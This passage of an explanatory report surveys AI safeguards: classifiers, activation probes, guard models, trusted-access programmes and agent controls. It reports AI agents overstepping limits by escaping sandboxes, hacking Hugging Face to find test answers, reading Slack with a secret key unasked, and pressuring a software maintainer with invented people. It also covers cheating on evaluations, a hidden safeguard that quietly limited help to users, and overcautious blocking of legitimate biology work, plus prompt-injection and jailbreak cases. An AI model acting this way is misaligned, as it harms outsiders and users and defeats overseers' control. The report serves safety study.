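| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. None found an attack that got all eight answers, even at the half-detail standard, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

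The cost saving is certain, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system had the same weakness rate as the exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would find 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the oldest design's rate, the average would be 3.7, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between campaigns. It is fairly safe to conclude that the final system is about as robust as the more expensive ones, which is a considerable achievement at 3.5% of the original cost.

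A bounty programme also attracts only some of the people who might attack a system. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that had no probe, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the 0.38% came from an early version and a small sample. Anthropic's later implementation of the same design refused 0.073% of requests, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

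### Probes at other developers

Google also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. It uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

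Kramár and colleagues are more cautious about probes than Anthropic, which says that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output. They found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, where averaging across tokens can hide a small harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. The two positions are compatible if probes are used mainly to reduce the computation needed for screening and to add some independent evidence, which is how both companies use them.

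A more elaborate probe can do better than a text classifier. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one for Reflection AI's model Beam. Their probe keeps a running memory of the whole conversation, whereas Anthropic's scores each token's activations separately and then averages over nearby tokens. They also labelled individual passages as harmful or harmless, so the probe could learn to flag a harmful request without flagging the refusal that followed. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to check the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations.

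The Beam probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though it needed an extra graphics processor. When the researchers replayed attacks that other people had made against Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Those attackers had not been trying to get past the probe, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would stop attackers who were.

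### The narrow list of protected subjects

All eight target questions in the 2026 tests of Constitutional Classifiers concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and so did the rules behind the classifiers. The tests therefore don't measure how well the system would stop scams, harassment or advice on self-harm. This narrow scope probably also helps explain the low refusal rate, because few people ask about anything close to these weapons.

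Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to more subjects, though still only a few. It uses similar classifiers for cybersecurity and biology on Claude Fable 5, and its help page also mentions classifiers for developing frontier language models and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Cybersecurity is likely to be harder to screen than nerve agents, since defenders ask for much of the same help as attackers.

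### Guard models that anyone can use

Other companies can't install Anthropic's classifiers in their own products, but they can download a guard model, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Well-known families include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They cover many kinds of harm, and newer ones were trained on far more examples. According to *TRACE* (2026), the first Llama Guard had about 14,000 and Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million.

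The best guard models do well on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 guard models and general-purpose models under the same conditions. Qwen3Guard's eight-billion-parameter version detected 94.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged none of 300 harmless ones, taking about a fifth of a second per request. The best general-purpose models were no more accurate and took longer. But the test used only clear-cut cases, and borderline cases matter most to a deployer.

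Disguised requests gave much worse results. Waibl and colleagues put harmful and harmless questions into the same jailbreak wording, and every specialised jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard, which had the highest detection rate, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, apparently reacting more to the wording than to the intent. This is arguably defensible, since few honest users write that way, but it would be a nuisance for those who do.

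Rankings also vary with the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen guard models on several datasets. On three of them, Llama Guard 4 missed 38%, 16% and 69% of the harmful items, while Qwen3Guard's largest version missed 8%, 15% and 26%. Some of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model that the company Astroware built with Anthropic's constitutional method. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent errors and decided that the test's label was wrong in about half of them. One test, for example, had marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Astroware was judging by its own rules, so the true share may be lower. An English test would also not show that Astroware's smaller model wrongly flagged about two-thirds of safe requests in Indian and Southeast Asian languages.

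Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, asked whether one guard model should cover every kind of harm. The rules for different harms can conflict. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission has broken a rule, even though a content filter would find nothing harmful in the text. The researchers combined nine existing collections into a test called GuardZoo, with 32,460 conversations and 15 categories of harm. Three language models labelled the conversations, and people settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed.

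They then trained five small models, each for one area, and compared them with single models trained on all the data. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which are high only when a guard model catches most of the harmful content and is usually right when it flags something.

| Area | Specialist, 0.6 billion parameters | Single model, 0.6 billion | Single model, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
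| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |

Specialising helped most with agent safety, where a small specialist model easily beat a single model more than ten times its size. It helped less with cybersecurity and physical harm, and the large single model did better in the other two areas. In practice, another model also has to select which specialists to use. The complete system scored 71.0 for identifying the category of harm, barely ahead of the best single model's 70.5. Its advantage was larger on conversations from sources absent from the training data, but every system performed poorly at identifying the right category for those conversations.

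Specialist models showed a clearer benefit when Mo and colleagues introduced the five areas one after another. Single models got worse at identifying categories of harm as they learned new areas. With specialist models, the researchers could add an area by training one new small model and updating the model that chooses between them, without changing the others. Specialist models may therefore be easier to maintain as new threats appear, even in areas where they are no more accurate.

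## False alarms, fallback models and access for vetted users

Setting a classifier's threshold more strictly means it misses less harm but blocks more legitimate work. Better classifiers make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but serious misuse is so rare that even a very accurate one will flag mostly innocent people.

### Why most flags are wrong

A hypothetical service handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

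correct flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500

share of flags that are correct = 9.5 / (9.5 + 500) ≈ 1.9%

The classifier misses only half a harmful exchange on average, but about 98% of its flags are wrong. That share depends on how many of the users' exchanges are harmful, as well as on the classifier. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the same classifier would flag 950 of them and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

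A developer that closed accounts after a single flag would, in the original example, punish about fifty innocent customers for every guilty one. Blocking the answer is a milder step, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful, H the damage if the model answers a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm when

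p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the example p is about 0.019, so blocking is worthwhile if H is more than about 53 times C. A request for help with a nerve agent would probably meet that condition even if p were a thousand times smaller, but a request for a rude joke would not. Developers can't use the formula to set the threshold, because nobody can put a reliable figure on H for a biological weapon. The formula does suggest two ways to reduce the damage from false alarms without a better classifier. One is a fallback model that answers blocked requests in place of the main model, which lowers C because the user still gets something useful. The other is vetting, which lowers p for the people who pass it, so the developer can block them less often.

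### Why no guard can be perfect for every policy

Amer, Kinczel and Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) that for some policies no classifier can fully escape the trade-off. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that looks at a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the language model can produce any finite text, as they assume, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it.

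If an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy, it can serve as a perfect guard. The other half of the proof shows that a perfect guard would provide such an algorithm. To check a text, someone could run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produced that text. The search must end because the model can produce any text. They would then give the guard the prompt and the text, and the guard's output would show whether the text breaks the policy. A perfect guard is therefore impossible if no algorithm can decide the policy.

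A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always tell whether a text breaks it, but a ban on all programs that would ever take a harmful action is undecidable. For example, a program that performs a long calculation and then deletes a hospital's files does harm only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will end. Every guard makes infinitely many mistakes on an undecidable policy, and any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless texts.

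The theorem does not establish how often a guard will be wrong in practice, so it is no evidence that any particular product has a high error rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden while wrongly blocking as small a share of outputs as one likes. It only has to recognise the permitted texts on a finite list that covers nearly everything likely to come up, though the result does not show how to build such a guard. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, for which a perfect guard exists in principle.

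However, a low average error does not guarantee protection against an attacker, who can deliberately choose unusual texts. Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to ask for a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker, instead of systems that never produce some kind of content. They also want policymakers to count the harm of blocking, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy.

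### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model belongs to its "Mythos" class, which is more capable than its Opus models. Anthropic had concluded that this class posed a substantial risk of uplift, the ability to do harm that a model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company decides which cybersecurity requests to block. Some requests are plainly harmless, and others, such as building a chain of exploits, are plainly dangerous. Between them are ambiguous tasks such as searching software for vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders both do. Anthropic blocks the dangerous and ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

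The margin allows for classifier errors and makes small jailbreaks less useful. If an attacker's technique gets only slightly past the classifier, it reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. In June, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and regarded the bypass as minor, though it led to Fable 5's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

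The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost everything. A year earlier, in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan had described trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer sure that a narrow block was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In Anthropic's tests, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without specific training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

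### What happens to a blocked request

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no fallback. But a biology student would have seen fallbacks constantly, unlike a novelist, who might never have seen one.

How much users lose when a fallback model answers depends on how much weaker it is at their task. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Outside researchers using Fable 5 for the same work got answers from Opus instead.

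According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A deployer using the API has to set up fallback itself, and until it does, a flagged request ends without an answer. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything, including biology requests, so biologists who are wrongly flagged pay too.

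OpenAI interrupts work on its Astra model when it detects suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports the company's warning that false alarms could slow, pause or stop tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT the user may get a chance to review the flagged action, but through the API the task stops. Interrupting an agent hours into a job is likely to be more disruptive than giving a weaker answer, although it gives a person the chance to catch an agent doing something unauthorised.

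### The hidden safeguard

In the system card for Fable 5, a safety document published with the model, Anthropic disclosed that the model would detect requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry that followed. By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

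Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. An attacker who can't see the boundary will find it harder to get around, but honest users can't see it either. A researcher whose experiment went badly would not know whether the idea was poor or the safeguard had limited Claude's help, and users can't report false positives they don't know about. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions counted fallbacks, so it presumably left out requests that this safeguard affected.

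This safeguard also involves a conflict of interest that the weapons safeguards don't, because the people it restricts include Anthropic's competitors. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic has kept it for a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines.

### The August rewrite

In August Anthropic released a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Staff, advised by experts inside and outside Anthropic, had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could do more for doctors and nurses.

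Several weeks of work removed most of the biology fallbacks. Anthropic argues that delaying the release until this work was done would have kept the model from everyone, including people with no interest in biology, for weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence of the wide margin as a temporary measure. The 85% figure does not measure whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research.

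Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and better rules may not help much there. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A drug company or a poisoner could ask for help with that work, and the text of the request alone would not show which of them had sent it.

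### The same model with fewer safeguards

Developers deal with this problem through trusted access, which gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security specialists and companies that maintain critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. When Fable 5 came out in June, the group could move to Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

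Other security workers can now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
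| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access also needs evidence that it does this work. A testing firm might show a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own team might provide proof of its security programme and a redacted test report. For the top tier, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting, unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers.

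OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The company had been building up to it since at least April, when it was extending an earlier scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations doing defensive work, makes several general models refuse less but leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. Daybreak Red, for approved businesses that test systems by attacking them, reduces Astra's refusals and adds models specialised in cybersecurity, the newest of which needs separate approval. Users in both tiers still meet some safeguards.

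Google has staggered access over time as well as between users. It launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Only partners' internal security teams may use the models. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon about a month later, it first gave some of these partners and its own staff a version without cyber guardrails. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that developers, businesses and consumers would get access later, starting with paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers. Google was still using early testers' feedback to adjust the public version's safeguards.

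Biologists have had to wait longer. In June Anthropic expected to give some biomedical researchers access within weeks to a version that kept the cyber safeguards but dropped those for biology and chemistry. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos and other models with more permissive biology safeguards, but IntuitionLabs, a third-party site, described it in September as invitation-only. OpenAI limits its Life Science Research Special Access Program to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. For biology access, it checks applicants' identity and affiliation and whether the proposed research fits their institution's mission.

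### What defenders gain

The main argument for restricted early access is that it lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls this period an "adaptation window". Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software many others depend on, since one repair there can protect millions of people.

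In an early example, the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. But Zorz notes that Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it. Finding the flaw protects people only once hospitals install a fix.

Glasswing's partners had about two months with a Mythos-class model before the public got Fable 5. Their advantage continues while Fable 5's cyber safeguards hold, but it won't last indefinitely because open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber skills. An organisation that takes a year to update its systems would get little from the head start.

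### Unequal access and private gatekeepers

Trusted access favours organisations that can prove they are trustworthy. A large bank has certificates, a security team and perhaps a contact at Google Cloud, which receives applications to Fairwind. A small water company may have none of these, even though it needs help more.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to address this. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI set aside $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months. Priority goes to groups including essential services, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Anthropic lets individual researchers apply for Defense Access, and small testing firms can offer client references and staff qualifications instead of an accreditation.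 These measures do more to reduce the cost of access than to ease the vetting. Individuals still can't apply for Daybreak Red, so an unpaid maintainer of widely used software can't apply for Astra with reduced refusals.

Access also depends on nationality. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. It was still negotiating access for partners abroad when Fable 5 returned.

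A related objection is that private companies decide who may use a tool that could affect public safety, and because they also sell it, they may have reasons to favour a large customer. OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and Anthropic publishes detailed criteria. A rejected applicant to the Cyber Verification Program can apply again after seven days, but the same company decides the new application. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

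Amer and colleagues argue that accountable people need the information and authority to challenge a guardrail's decisions. Allowing appeals to an outside body would partly meet that need. Government involvement, as in the top tier of Anthropic's programme, reduces the company's sole control over access, but it does little to help a foreign electricity company that must now satisfy the US government as well. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

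### Stolen and resold accounts

A vetted account is worth stealing because whoever controls it gets the model with fewer safeguards. The risk that at least one account is stolen grows with the number of accounts. For illustration, suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one organisation loses control of an account that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

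Much of the vetting process is therefore about account security. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key and turns off password sign-in for their accounts. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even for its lowest tier. The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

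Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid partners from reselling access. A contract can't stop a dishonest employee, so the companies also need to notice misuse. Anthropic keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, although some customers with strict privacy requirements are exempt. Monitoring can limit what a thief does with a stolen account over several weeks. It helps less if the thief needs only one answer about a pathogen, which may partly explain why companies have opened access more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity.

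## Safeguards on models that act through tools

Developers built refusal training, classifiers and account checks mainly for models that answer questions. If such a model gives a dangerous answer, a person still has to act on it. An agent can send emails, run programs or move money itself, and people may not check what it did until afterwards.

### How an agent can do harm

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming mail, matches each invoice to an order and pays it through the company's bank. It receives an invoice that seems to come from the company's timber supplier. The file contains a prompt injection, hidden text that instructs the agent to replace the supplier's bank details with new ones and pay at once.

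The attacker wants the agent to open an attachment, update a supplier record and send a payment. The agent does all of these every day, so a classifier that checked the steps separately might find nothing to block. The steps together reveal the fraud, because the new account number came from the same file that asked for the money.

An agent can also overstep its task with no attacker involved. If the firm tells it to clear all overdue invoices by Friday and one lacks a manager's approval, it might look for a way to pay that invoice anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind of persistence, in which models doing office work met a barrier such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without other safeguards that might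 have stopped many of the attempts.

### Permissions and isolation

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. The furniture maker's agent needs to read invoices and propose payments but not to change bank details, so the firm can leave that to an employee. The hidden instruction then fails even if the agent tries to follow it, because the payment system will still send the money to the timber supplier's existing account. A daily limit on payments would also cap the loss if the attacker had registered as a supplier months earlier. The drawback is some extra work whenever a supplier really does change banks.

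The firm can also run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. If the agent opens attachments in a sandbox with no internet connection or customer data, a harmful program in the invoice can do little damage and has nothing to steal. Isolation does not protect the payment, because the agent needs some connection to the bank to make it.

A sandbox can also fail to contain a model if it is set up incorrectly. Anthropic found four cybersecurity tests in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers the first three cases, in which Claude got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An engineering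 head quoted by SecurityBrief UK recommends blocking internet access for agents by default and granting it only when a task needs it.

### Asking a person first

The firm can require a person's approval for large payments and for any payment to a new account. A clerk who saw the malicious invoice's account number beside the old one could phone the timber supplier to check the change, using a number the firm already had. Approval would add little protection if the clerk saw only the agent's summary, with a familiar name and a plausible amount, or if the clerk had to approve 200 payments a day and had stopped reading them.

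OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. The company tested its models with and without the policy on simulated office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows how often things went wrong.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
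| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal, but it helped Astra less because Astra's training had already removed most of the errors. Although OpenAI made the tasks hard on purpose, a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions is a good reason not to let the model alone decide when to ask for authorisation. A bank can, for example, require a second person's code before it releases a payment, so that the safeguard does not depend on the agent's judgement.

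An agent that asks for permission also needs a person available to answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke such attacks, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was a standard automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated that message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. If the furniture maker's agent asks about a new bank account at midnight, the payment should wait until a clerk answers.

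### Separating instructions from content

A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of an invoice as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence makes it follow some tokens and ignore others. Developers therefore label where each part came from and train the model to treat files and web pages as information only. OpenAI does this partly by having an automated red-teaming agent attack the model during training. A model trained this way should treat the hidden text in the invoice as information, because the furniture maker didn't write it, and carry on matching invoices to orders.

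In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%. As with refusal rates, though, small chances add up for an attacker who can try repeatedly. One firm would probably notice a thousand fraudulent invoices, but an attacker could send one to each of a thousand firms, and about two would work at that failure rate.

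Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found a higher risk using 1,810 attacks selected from its own red-teaming arena. The attacks had goals such as data theft and unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The attacks came from contests held before Astra's release, so an attacker who targeted Astra specifically might succeed more often.

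The furniture maker can also enforce the separation in its own software. One component, which has no payment tools, reads the invoice and fills in a form with the supplier number, the order number and the amount. The agent that pays receives only the form. Hidden text could still produce a wrong amount, but the form has no field for new bank details or instructions. This works well for invoices but would be much harder for an agent that answers suppliers' complaints, because that agent has to read whatever the suppliers write.

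### Monitoring that can pause a task

A monitor checks an agent's work as it happens and can stop the agent before its next step. In the invoice case, it might flag that the agent read a file from outside the firm and then tried to change a bank account, and hold the payment until a clerk has reviewed it. If the alarm is false, the timber supplier gets its money a few hours late. If the monitor checked the records only the next morning, the firm would have to try to recover money it had already sent.

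When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use in this way, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of protection behind the model's own training. It has found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

To estimate how often Astra would overstep in ordinary work, OpenAI had it redo the last stage of 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 such cases for Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used a service's secret key to read Slack messages without asking. Astra's rate of 0.063% is low, but a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such cases.

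### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The models got out of their sandbox and onto the internet. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it probably held the answers to the exercises. They also used a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, though a Modal representative told Claims Journal (*OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that its own platform was not compromised.

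To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox was also off, so neither safeguard could stop the models when the isolation failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

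Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That may well be right, and is somewhat reassuring about the products customers use. But developers test their newest and most capable models before release, often with safeguards off, so safeguards that exist only in the public product don't cover some of the riskiest work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen its controls.

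AISI, a government institute, discovered a similar incident in its own testing on 28 July. A week earlier it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, but in this incident the agents' actions affected people outside the test. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the other incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools, but that is harder to believe of AISI.

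AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic, its developer, confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

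AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not thought it necessary to tell them to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain why agents overstepped, since some did so in runs where they had everything they needed.

General security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then the activity was up to three days old. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

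### What the October follow-up found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in simulation. They edited the agent's notes to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 of these edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, even though, when asked separately, it usually recognised that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

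Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5. A firm that tests an agent by asking whether it would pay a suspicious invoice may therefore learn little about what the agent will do halfway through a long and frustrating task.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5's reasoning was motivated. It often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and these always favoured carrying on. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

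They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Three of those four were later Anthropic models. Their low rates suggest rapid progress, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain their good behavior.

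### Why Astra did well in one test and badly in another

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added a second target, which the models had no permission to attack, to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attacked the off-limits targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned task only 1.3% of the time and so could have benefited from a shortcut.

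AISI's September results seem to contradict this. In its simulations, also without cyber classifiers, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Both results can be true because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's test had two planted services close to the assigned task. AISI's agents started with a record of failed attempts and what looked like accidental internet access, and they could attack strangers' software. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, which may have taught Astra to leave nearby test systems alone, but not systems belonging to outsiders.

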